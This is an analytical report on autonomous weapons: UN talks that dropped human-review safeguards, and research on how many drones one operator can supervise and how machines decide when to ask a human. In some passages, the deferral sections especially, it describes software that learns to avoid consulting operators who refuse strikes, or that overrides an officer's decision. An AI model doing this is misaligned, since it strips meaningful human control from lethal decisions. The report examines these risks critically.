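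The fine-tuning was extensive. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays the Washington Post's account of the last day, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats pressed for deletions in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no outside observers present. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The revisions took up the final 15 hours, according to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*.

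That day, states lost the requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably, the reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The group then adopted its report by consensus on September 4.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible human chain of command | Included | Kept |
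| Target types, duration and area | Limits on each | Kept, as "appropriate" limits |
| Number of engagements | A limit | Not among the limits that 日本時事新聞 lists |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Kept, where feasible |
| Automation bias | Steps to prevent and reduce it | Kept |
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Gone by July |
| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | Restricted | Gone on September 3 |
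| Ethical considerations | Included | Gone on the last day |
| Predictability and reliability | Added in 2026 | Gone on the last day |
| Human review of targets identified by AI | Added in 2026 | Gone on the last day |

The general call for human judgment and control seems to have survived in some form. On the last evening, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text's references to "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard. It added that nobody should read them as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The United Nations transcript of the session shows no other delegation disputing that reading.

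The loss of the words "predictable and reliable" matters more as people intervene less. An operator who looks at every truck can catch some of the software's mistakes, but a commander who launches a drone and waits for it to return has to rely on it behaving as expected.

### Would the measures limit an operator's workload?

The limits on targets, time and area restrict the weapon and have little bearing on who watches it. If the commander in the farmland example sends out ten drones for an hour and allows each to strike twice, one decision could lead to twenty strikes, and the limits would be the same whether five operators were watching or one. The limits still help the commander decide on better information, because less can change between the decision and the strike on a short mission over a small area.

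A cap on engagements comes closest to limiting how much a person can hand over at once, but its value depends on whether it applies to each drone or to the whole operation. Under a cap per drone, the commander can double the number of strikes by doubling the number of drones, while a cap on the whole operation would hold however many drones took part. The December draft listed the cap under "the scale of the operation" but did not make clear which kind of cap this was.

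The draft let states meet the deactivation measure with a self-destruct mechanism instead of an operator. A drone that switches itself off after an hour would satisfy the measure even if nobody were watching the screen. Where an operator can deactivate the drone, the measure has the same weakness as the stop button in the Senate's bill, because an operator with too many drones may never get to use it.

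The rule on mission parameters would involve a person again when a drone was about to leave its assigned task, much as the US directive does. This could add to the operator's work at a bad moment, because several drones might need new instructions at once, and the draft specified no time for responding.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could, in principle, limit both the number and pace of decisions, but it is as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". A state could read it as ruling out rushed approvals or as accepting a commander's judgment before launch. Turkey's statement supports the second reading.

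Of the measures that were kept, the one on automation bias deals most directly with how well people check a machine's proposals. A government that took it seriously would have to consider workload, since a hurried person is more likely to approve a target without checking it properly. But in December states had agreed only to reduce the bias "as much as possible", and that draft did not require them to measure it.

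The deleted provision on human review might have done more. If it applied to every target, each strike would have required some human attention, and the number of operators would have limited the number of strikes. Even then, an army could have complied by having an operator glance at each target. If the provision allowed a single review of a target list before launch, it would have changed little for the operator.

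Many weapons with a human in the loop fall outside the text, because the agreed description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific targets and the timing. An operator who approves sixty targets an hour from a list compiled by software is, at least formally, making those decisions. The measures on automation bias and human control would then not apply where hurried approval is most likely. On the last evening, the chair closed one possible gap by explaining that "specific group of targets" does not cover a mere class of target, a distinction the US directive also draws.

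The December draft also did not address staffing and shifts, what a weapon should do when its radio link fails, or whether it may attack when an operator does not object. It called for tests of the weapon in realistic simulations but not for tests of how many weapons a crew can handle.

### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened on November 16 with several proposals for what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions first. Another proposal gave states until 2028, with 15 days of talks a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference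 in 2031.

Early in the week most states backed the plan for a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the wording then weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, but his account is the most detailed available. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in brackets, which showed that delegates had not agreed on it. On Friday the draft referred first to a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, then to a "protocol", and then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions.

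At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate had reportedly told others that he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 states had dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

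Under the final document, the expert group must spell out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states can put it into practice. It must also consider whether states need to codify or develop the law further. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on March 1, 2027. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Since the group must adopt that report by consensus too, Russia or the United States could block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

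The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement". Both have a point. States have returned to the verb "elaborate", which they used in 2021, but back then they asked only for "possible measures". They have now endorsed a set of elements and ordered a full document by a set date. Still, the outcome offers nothing before 2028 to those who wanted binding limits on autonomous weapons before more armies buy them.

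### Why states disagree

The American case for a non-binding document rests mainly on speed and flexibility. States can apply it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and can revise it as technology and military practice change. The United States also argues that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Breaking Defense (2023) described an older worry that a treaty would hold back the countries that obey it. These points are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, but a government can drop a voluntary commitment as quickly as it adopted it, and may be most tempted to do so during a war.

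According to Jurist, Russia contends that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The first claim is true in that a commander who sends a drone against civilians breaks the law whatever software the drone carries. The states that want a treaty reply that this law was not designed for targeting decisions made by machines. Its general duties do not specify how large an area or how long a mission is acceptable when the weapon will choose the targets.

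China has kept its position more flexible. In October it abstained, joining neither the treaty's supporters nor its open opponents. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it had argued that states should prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It described the unacceptable kind as having, among other features, no human intervention throughout the process and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. This approach gives states a clear target for a ban while leaving them free to use autonomy in other weapons. The ban would probably cover very few weapons, because a designer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

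Support for a treaty is broad, though counts differ in what they include. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states at the conference as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty. Some military powers are hard to place on either side. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement at all. But it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and it wanted them agreed by all the states concerned, including those with the most advanced technology. If the main producers stay out of a treaty, it will not restrain them. Supporters can answer that waiting for those producers lets them decide whether there will ever be a treaty.

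The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) bases its case on the likelihood that users will not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. The organisation wants one ban on weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict and another on weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

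The Red Cross would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To show the danger of allowing other targets, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, which presents the same problem as the requisitioned farm truck. The rule would make light supervision safer by removing many of the decisions that need time, because a tank seldom stops being a military object while a drone is in the air. It would not give an operator more time for each decision that remains.

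The seven states' plan for a protocol listed no specific prohibitions or restrictions, and the additions the Red Cross proposed in August concerned targets, not crews. A binding treaty could therefore let each army decide how many weapons to assign each operator, unless negotiators take up the subject, which they have discussed little so far.

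## How many machines can one person supervise?

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the Geneva measures limit how many weapons an army may assign to one operator. Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) introduced the measure. Published figures range from one drone to 174 vehicles per person. Much of that range comes from differences in what the person had to do for each machine, and very few of the studies involved a decision to fire.

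### The arithmetic of fan-out

A robot left alone usually performs worse as time passes, because sooner or later it meets something it cannot handle. The designer sets a minimum level of performance, and neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before it falls below that level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction of the operator's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. If that fraction is a tenth, ten robots will keep the operator fully occupied. Fan-out is the fraction turned upside down:

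fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose each drone over the farmland can search for nine minutes before it needs the operator, usually because it has flagged a truck, and the operator takes one minute to study the picture and decide. Fan-out is then ten. An engineer could raise it to 28 either by redesigning the screen so that each decision takes 20 seconds, or by letting the software settle more cases itself so that a drone needs the operator only after 27 minutes.

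| Design | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Requests per drone per hour | Attention per drone per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 | 6 | 6 minutes |
| Shorter decisions | 9 minutes | 20 seconds | 28 | About 6.4 | Just over 2 minutes |
| Rarer decisions | 27 minutes | 1 minute | 28 | About 2.1 | Just over 2 minutes |

If decisions are shorter, the operator still sees about as many trucks from each drone but has a third of the time to judge each one. If decisions are rarer, the operator has a full minute for each truck but never sees roughly two-thirds of the trucks that the original drones would have flagged. Fan-out would be 28 whether the software left those trucks alone or attacked them, though the difference would matter a great deal to a lawyer.

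The result also depends on what the designer counts as good performance. Olsen and Goodrich let the measure vary with the task, and for an assault they suggest counting targets destroyed and losses taken. By that measure, a drone that mistook grain trucks for army trucks could keep attacking for a long time without any apparent drop in performance, so its neglect time would look excellent. Olsen and Goodrich do warn that a robot's performance at a given moment can be misleading, as when it closes quickly on its goal while driving into a dead end.

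### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula works best for identical machines that do separate jobs and never need help at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich knew that real robots would not fit it exactly. For instance, neglect time and interaction time affect each other. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the orders could use up all the time saved. Designers can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, and people who distrust a robot shorten it by stepping in sooner than they need to.

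Interaction also takes more effort as the number of robots grows. The operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and then express the plan as commands. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the second step, catching up with a robot's situation, probably does most to cap fan-out, however capable the robots become. An operator who turns to a new drone has to work out which road is in the picture and whether there is a village just outside the frame. A minute may be enough for someone who has been following that drone, but too short for someone who has just left another one. (The two researchers wrote of "effort" because an observer can't easily tell when someone is thinking about a robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, later restated the measure in terms of time.)

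A fan-out of ten also assumes an operator who is busy every second. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Limiting the operator's workload to that level would reduce the number of drones from ten to seven in the original design, and from 28 to about 19 in the two faster designs.

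### When drones have to wait

Two drones may flag trucks within seconds of each other, and the operator can only think hard about one at a time. The second drone then has to wait. It also waits if the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request waits an average of one minute, fan-out for the original design drops from ten to 5.5. The two improved designs no longer tie, as fan-out falls to 7.75 with shorter decisions but only to 14.5 with rarer ones. This is because drones that ask three times as often also wait three times as often. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of shorter decisions, since they also shorten the queue, but they don't help when the operator has missed a drone's request. Waiting therefore gives engineers a reason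 to prefer drones that seldom ask, even though this takes more decisions away from the operator.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on twelve people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones took off with targets and routes already assigned, and the operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened. The researchers split the operators into four groups of three and gave each group a display with a different amount of automation. With the most automated display, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each step. Before firing, the software checked that the drone was at the right target, armed and on schedule, but the operator had to judge whether firing was appropriate.

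Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. Problems that operators had not noticed caused 63 percent of the waiting in quiet sessions and 72 percent in busy ones. The operators who struggled most had a display meant to reduce their workload by warning them of busy periods ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule. It seems to have made them worse supervisors, because they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help.

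The veto display had the smallest reduction, 36 percent, which is unsurprising because the drones could fire without the operator doing anything. The researchers measured delays and capacity but did not test whether people vetoed the right shots. The percentages are also rough, because only three people used each display. Still, this is one of the few experiments on fan-out in which the machines fired weapons, and the operators lost track of some of their four drones.

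### Ways to raise the number

The simplest way to raise fan-out is to let each machine do more on its own. On one American project, researchers wrote software that sent out a replacement when a drone's battery ran low, so that the operator did not have to arrange the swap. Automating tasks like changing a battery or flying around a tree takes no judgment over force away from people. Even this kind of help has a drawback, though. Hussein and Abbass cite a study in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about what the team was doing as its autonomy increased.

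Software that selects targets is different, and operators can find it hard to tell when software is doing so. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023) describes swarm software in which the operator orders a general tactic and each robot breaks it down into simpler actions. In one example, a robot driving to an assigned spot detects a danger it cannot escape, interrupts its journey and engages the threat, although the operator would have ordered only a move.

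Group commands save far more time. When an operator instructs robots one by one, the work grows in proportion to their number, and it can grow faster if they must coordinate closely. A single order to a group takes about as long for fifty robots as for five. Suppose the operator spends one minute on an order that covers ten of the farmland drones. That is six seconds per drone, so with nine minutes of neglect, fan-out rises to 91. A minute's thought is probably enough for an order to search the eastern fields. It would be enough for an order to attack ten trucks only if the trucks were so alike that one judgment could cover them all, such as vehicles in a single military column. Ten trucks on ten farm roads may each have different people nearby.

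Operators can also do much of their thinking beforehand. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the roboticist Julie Adams compares a swarm operator to an American football quarterback, who picks a play from a prepared list and adjusts it to the conditions. The operator's workload rose while they adjusted a play and dropped sharply after they sent it to the vehicles. Launching a complete mission plan did not change the workload, because the operator only had to press a button. If such a plan included strikes, pressing the button could authorise all of them, and the person who pressed it might not have written the plan.

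With alerts by exception, the software calls the operator only when it detects a problem, so the operator doesn't have to watch machines that are working well. The software therefore needs a rule for when to ask a person. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate the danger of a bad rule with a security guard whose screen switches to whichever camera detects the most movement. In a windstorm, the screen will mostly show trees. A similar rule for search drones might fill the screen with tractors and delay the operator's review of the one doubtful army truck. Operators keep the whole decision to strike when an alert asks for their approval, but only part of it when they can only veto.

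Better displays are the least controversial way to save time. The system Adams worked on used simple icons to show each vehicle's condition and hid information the operator did not need at that moment. It is easy to decide what an operator needs to know about a battery, but harder to summarise what they need for a decision to strike, because a picture cropped to a target truck may leave out the farmhouse beside it.

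### DARPA's swarms

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the Pentagon, set out to increase the number of machines each person could supervise. Its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme aimed to let one person supervise a group of drones that worked together despite poor communications. In an earlier experiment that Taranta and colleagues describe as a forerunner of DARPA's later swarm work, two people controlled fifty aircraft.

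DARPA then went much further with OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Over about five years, two teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in cities and tested them in mock battles at military training sites. Taranta and colleagues, whose team came from the defence company Northrop Grumman, had to support 250 connected vehicles and let one operator control at least 150. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one user controlled 84 drones and 90 ground robots, 174 vehicles in total. The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, had also planned for 250. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team's entire fleet had 139 drones and 44 ground robots, 183 vehicles in total.

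The Northrop Grumman ratio counts only the person giving orders to the swarm. The team in fact divided the human work into five roles, based on how much one person could handle without becoming overloaded:

- a commander set the objectives and planned the mission;
- the operator turned the plan into orders for the swarm;
- an engineer watched the network and the condition of individual vehicles;
- a field officer managed launches, recovery and safety;
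- support staff recovered vehicles and prepared them to go out again.

Taranta and colleagues expect the need for support staff to shrink as the technology matures, but an army that budgeted for one person per 174 vehicles would at first have too few people. Any savings at the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will depend on how many people each machine requires. The division of labour also affects who exercises judgment. The commander knows the purpose of the mission but gives no direct orders to the swarm, while the operator gives the orders and can ask the engineer to look into a vehicle that is behaving oddly. If the swarm carried weapons, the army would have to decide which of these people was responsible for checking a target.

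The Raytheon team also estimated its operators' workload at the final exercise, using body sensors and a formula with five components (Adams, Hamell and Walker, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the operators completed their missions. Adams told Oregon State University that the overload typically lasted three to five minutes and came at stressful times, such as a day when gusts reached 29 miles an hour. The operators said afterwards that they had never felt unable to continue.

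This is good evidence that one trained person can keep a large swarm moving through a town for hours. It is weaker than the number of vehicles suggests, because Adams and colleagues studied only two operators, both from the team that had built the system, and some missions mixed virtual vehicles with real ones. Completing the mission is also an easier test than controlling strikes, because a swarm can keep exploring a street during a five-minute overload and the operator can catch up later. With 28 drones and 20 seconds per decision, the farmland operator would receive about fifteen requests in five minutes. If each drone attacked after a 30-second veto period, many of those periods would expire before the overload ended.

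### What happens as fleets grow

The clearest recent study of fleet size comes from building inspection. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, July 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones through headsets that showed a miniature three-dimensional city. In each seven-minute session, they had to keep the drones safe and photograph as much of 18 building surfaces as possible. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening, why some drones had stopped and what would happen next.

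Before the test, they used fan-out to estimate how many drones a pilot could manage. In their early trials, each drone needed a person about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average, which gave a fan-out of 10.6 drones per pilot. They treat this as an upper limit, since bad radio links and the higher stakes of real flight would probably lengthen each interaction.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
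|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of individual drones, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of individual drones fell by more than a quarter between five and ten drones, so most of the loss came before the fleet reached the estimated limit of 10.6. Output per drone barely changed over the same range. Multiplying it by the number of drones gives about 198 inspected points with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with fifteen. A manager who looked only at total output would choose fifteen, even though the pilots by then knew much less about what each drone was doing. (Output per drone may have fallen at fifteen partly because the drones were running out of work, since there were only 532 points to inspect.)

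The pilots also worked differently when they had more drones. With five, they could improve the plan, for example by sending a drone to finish a small building first. With fifteen, most left the drones to the autopilot and reacted to alerts. One said five would be comfortable in the real world but "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator". Others wanted to group the drones and plan more before take-off, much as the OFFSET teams had done.

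Six pilots are too few for precise estimates, and the researchers say that the test did not cover military missions. The result still matters for weapons because the pilots followed the mission as a whole fairly well but lost track of individual drones. An overall picture is often enough for an inspector, but someone approving a strike needs to know about a specific drone, a specific truck and anyone standing near it.

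Fleets also change size during a mission, as drones crash, recharge or pass from one operator to another. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, April 2026) reports two online studies of such changes, with 16 and 18 participants. People watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured dots moving like a flock of drones. One dot disappeared partway through, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload.

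Adding or removing two drones made little difference to accuracy. After a small reduction, though, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, as if the strain of the larger group lingered. After a small increase, their reported workload was usually the same or lower. With changes of eight or more, these differences in workload largely disappeared, but accuracy fell when the number went up and rose when it went down. An officer who gives a tired operator's eight drones to a colleague might therefore expect the colleague to miss more at first. This is only a reasonable guess, because the participants were members of the public watching dots, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring.

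### From searching to choosing targets

In most of these studies, people moved machines around, watched them or searched with them. DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a robotics contest, gives a better idea of what happens when someone has to check each thing the machines find. Teams sent robots into tunnels and caves to find objects such as mobile phones. Only one person per team could control the robots, and each team had a limited number of attempts to report finds, so a careless report could waste one.

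*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of Colorado team whose robots explored without help and used image-recognition software to spot objects. The software merged similar sightings, and the supervisor could then look at the picture and the map and correct the object's type or position before submitting it. This is fairly close to approving a target that a drone has proposed, except that a mistake kills nobody and the object, such as a phone, stays still during the check.

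The ratios in this contest were modest. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory typically aimed to deploy four to six ground robots. Much of the gap between this number and OFFSET's 174 is due to caves, weak radio signals and large robots that took two people to lift, so checking accounts for at most part of it. The team also learned that automation can add work. Its first software assistant reminded the supervisor of each task, but the supervisor still had to start most tasks and confirm the results. For the final, the engineers automated many of these steps but still required a human to approve sending a robot into the cave.

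None of these experiments tested for automation bias or measured how well people judge whether a target is lawful as the number of machines grows. The OFFSET ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many armed drones one person could supervise while checking every target. If each of 174 drones flagged one vehicle an hour, an operator who spent a minute on each vehicle would need almost three hours to check one hour's vehicles. To keep up, the operator would have to make a decision about every 20 seconds, with no breaks and no time to monitor the rest of the swarm.

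## How do machines learn when to ask a human?

An operator who cannot check every vehicle can still check those that most need it, if something identifies them. Engineers increasingly let the machine decide when to involve a person. Its software estimates when it is likely to fail, calls a person in those cases and otherwise carries on alone. Most of these methods have one of two closely related aims: to maximise success at the task minus a penalty for each human intervention, or to do the task as well as possible within a fixed limit on interventions.

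Researchers have tested most of the methods on civilian tasks, such as folding cloth, exploring rough ground and sorting medical notes. When a robot drops a mug, everyone can see that it failed and it can usually try again, but a mistaken strike is permanent and the attacker may never learn that it was a mistake.

### Robots that hand over control

Much of this work grew out of imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying a person's demonstrations. The robot tends to fail in situations the demonstrations did not cover. In some methods, a supervisor watches the robot constantly and takes over when it seems to need help, which saves little of the supervisor's attention. In "robot-gated" methods, the software decides when to hand control to the supervisor.

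Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, started from the cost of interruptions. They defined the burden on a supervisor as

burden = (cost of a switch × number of switches) + number of actions by the supervisor

A switch is any change of control, from robot to person or back. A supervisor who steps in ten times for two actions each makes 20 switches, while one who steps in twice for ten actions each makes four. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the first supervisor spends 120 units of time and the second 40, although both perform 20 actions. The robot must match the supervisor's behaviour as closely as it can while keeping this burden under a set limit.

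An earlier method, SafeDAgger, predicted how far the robot's next action would differ from the supervisor's and called for help when the difference crossed a threshold. Because it used the same threshold to return control to the robot, control could switch back and forth repeatedly. LazyDAgger uses a stricter threshold for returning control. While the person is in charge, it also compares the robot's proposed action with the person's action instead of relying on a prediction. In three simulated walking tasks, with another program acting as the supervisor, these changes cut the number of switches by an average of 60 percent.

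Hoque and colleagues then had a real robot smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth ten times with each method. The robot never succeeded by imitation alone. It succeeded twice with SafeDAgger, with 53 switches of control between robot and supervisor, and eight times with LazyDAgger, with 21 switches. The supervisor performed more actions with LazyDAgger, 43 against 34, but in fewer and longer stretches. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask for help, although its planned action was far from what the supervisor would have done.

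Later that year, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) described a robot that asks for help when its situation is novel or risky. To measure novelty, engineers train several versions of the controller on different samples of the demonstrations. If the versions disagree about what to do next, the situation is probably unfamiliar. A separate model estimates risk from the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position. Risk covers familiar moments that require precision, such as threading a ring over a peg. The robot asks for help if either measure exceeds its threshold.

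The supervisor chooses how often the robot should get help, for example in 1 percent of time steps. The software then sets each threshold so that only the most novel or riskiest 1 percent of the situations the robot has met so far would exceed it. After training with ThriftyDAgger on the ring task, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, and in all 20 attempts when it could ask for help. Without help, it succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts after training with a supervisor who watched constantly and chose when to step in, and in 48 after training with LazyDAgger. In another test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game with cards. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, against 5.1 with the next best methods, and the players also found more pairs of cards.

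Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be "significantly lower at night", when fewer operators are available. That makes sense in a warehouse. Over the farmland, it could mean that the machine calls a human about a doubtful truck at noon but not at midnight, although the truck is no less likely to belong to a farmer. A budget set this way depends on how many people are on shift, not on how dangerous a mistake would be.

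### Sharing a few people among many robots

With a fleet, the software must also decide which robot gets help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure of how well a fleet uses its supervisors, which they called return on human effort:

return on human effort = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Their software gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends available supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if a supervisor is available. In the version that performed best, robots that had broken down and needed a reset usually came first, then those in uncertain situations, then those at risk of breaking down. But early in training, the software left broken robots idle so that people could teach the others.

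Hoque and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated robots with ten simulated supervisors. The method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. They then tried it on four real robot arms pushing blocks, with two people helping over the internet, and the advantage was small. They also assumed that supervisors were identical, always understood the situation and could move between robots without delay. It is especially doubtful that supervisors would always understand the situation, because people who supervise several drones lose track of individual machines.

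The measure would be a poor guide for weapons. Suppose one way of sharing supervisors yields 90 successes for nine units of human time, and another yields 60 successes for three units. Leaving aside the ratio of people to robots, which is the same for both, the first scores 9 and the second scores 15, even though the second completes a third fewer tasks. In the experiments, a failure earned no reward, so a strike on a farmer's truck would count the same as a block that never reached its goal unless the designer added a penalty for it.

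Newer systems come closer to a real control room. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe a system that compares each robot's progress with successful demonstrations and raises an alarm when it drifts too far from all of them. Alarms go into a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest one. They report that the system detected failures with nearly 95 percent accuracy on average across four tasks, including pouring marbles and folding towels. Over three rounds of testing and retraining, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier method that needed constant supervision.

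The detector has weaknesses that the average doesn't show. In a further comparison on one task, hanging a mug on a holder, it caught 78 percent of failures and raised false alarms in about 18 percent of successful runs. It also tends to detect a failure only after the robot has visibly gone wrong. ARMADA can then move the robot back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, but a missile strike on a truck can't be reversed this way.

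Other researchers no longer assume that all supervisors are the same. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes software that sends each failure to the operator with the best record on that kind of problem while spreading the work among operators. Fleets have also grown since the test with four arms. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training run with 96 real robots.

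### Classifiers that pass on uncertain cases

Search drones need classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "army truck" to what the camera sees. A classifier can withhold a label when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) traces the theory behind this approach to work by Chow in 1970.

A method called learning to defer also takes account of how good the expert is, since there is little point in passing a hard case to someone who will do no better. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in error is greater than the fee for asking. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds the option of acquiring extra information, for a further fee, to show the expert. For instance, a drone might use fuel on another pass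 over a truck before the operator decides.

Saying that a weapon "defers" difficult cases could mislead people in two ways. The expert in these models may be a human or another program, so a high deferral rate doesn't establish that people made the decisions. And in the method that Montreuil and colleagues propose, the software adjusts the expert's answer before using it. This is useful if a weather forecaster always predicts temperatures that are too high. In a targeting system, the software could ask an officer for a decision and then override it.

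Medical software shows how many errors can remain after deferral. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports that a classifier working alone would have made about 1,425 errors in a test of about 5,000 cases. With deferral, it accepted 3,615 of its own answers and passed the other 1,385 cases to reviewers. The accepted answers were 84.4 percent accurate, so about 564 of them were wrong. The paper assumes, without testing it, that reviewers would correct 70 percent of the errors in the cases they received, or about 603. That would leave about 822 errors, more than two-thirds of them in answers that no person had reviewed.

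Even perfect reviewers would have left the 564. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in businesses, points out that a deferral rate also does not measure "what happens to deferred cases". A buyer needs to know how accurate the machine is on the cases it keeps and how accurate people are on the cases they receive.

### Predicting whether the person will help

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained software to estimate from a robot's recent movements and its map how well the robot would do alone and how much progress would follow if a person stepped in. The robot asks mostly when it is predicted to do badly alone and, among those cases, more often when the predicted progress with help is high. Many earlier methods assumed that human help was always good.

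Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors, while also checking objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule (for example, when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds) and one with alerts from the trained software.

| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rule | Trained software |
|---|---|---|---|
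| Area explored, in square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to human help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

This is good evidence that asking less often can produce better results, at least with mostly inexperienced supervisors and a single robot. But the software scored human help by how much new ground the robot covered afterwards. If a designer trained an armed drone the same way but counted targets destroyed instead of ground covered, the software would score an operator's refusal to strike as no help. The drone would then learn to ask less often in situations where people tend to refuse.

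A person's usefulness also changes during a shift, but most deferral methods treat it as fixed, as Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Their method tracks an expert's recent record so the software can adapt when fatigue or bias affects the expert's judgment. They tested it on image labelling, medical diagnosis and hate speech. An army using it in a war would have to find out soon after each decision whether the operator had been right, which is often impossible when the target is far behind enemy lines.

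### When a call is worth its cost

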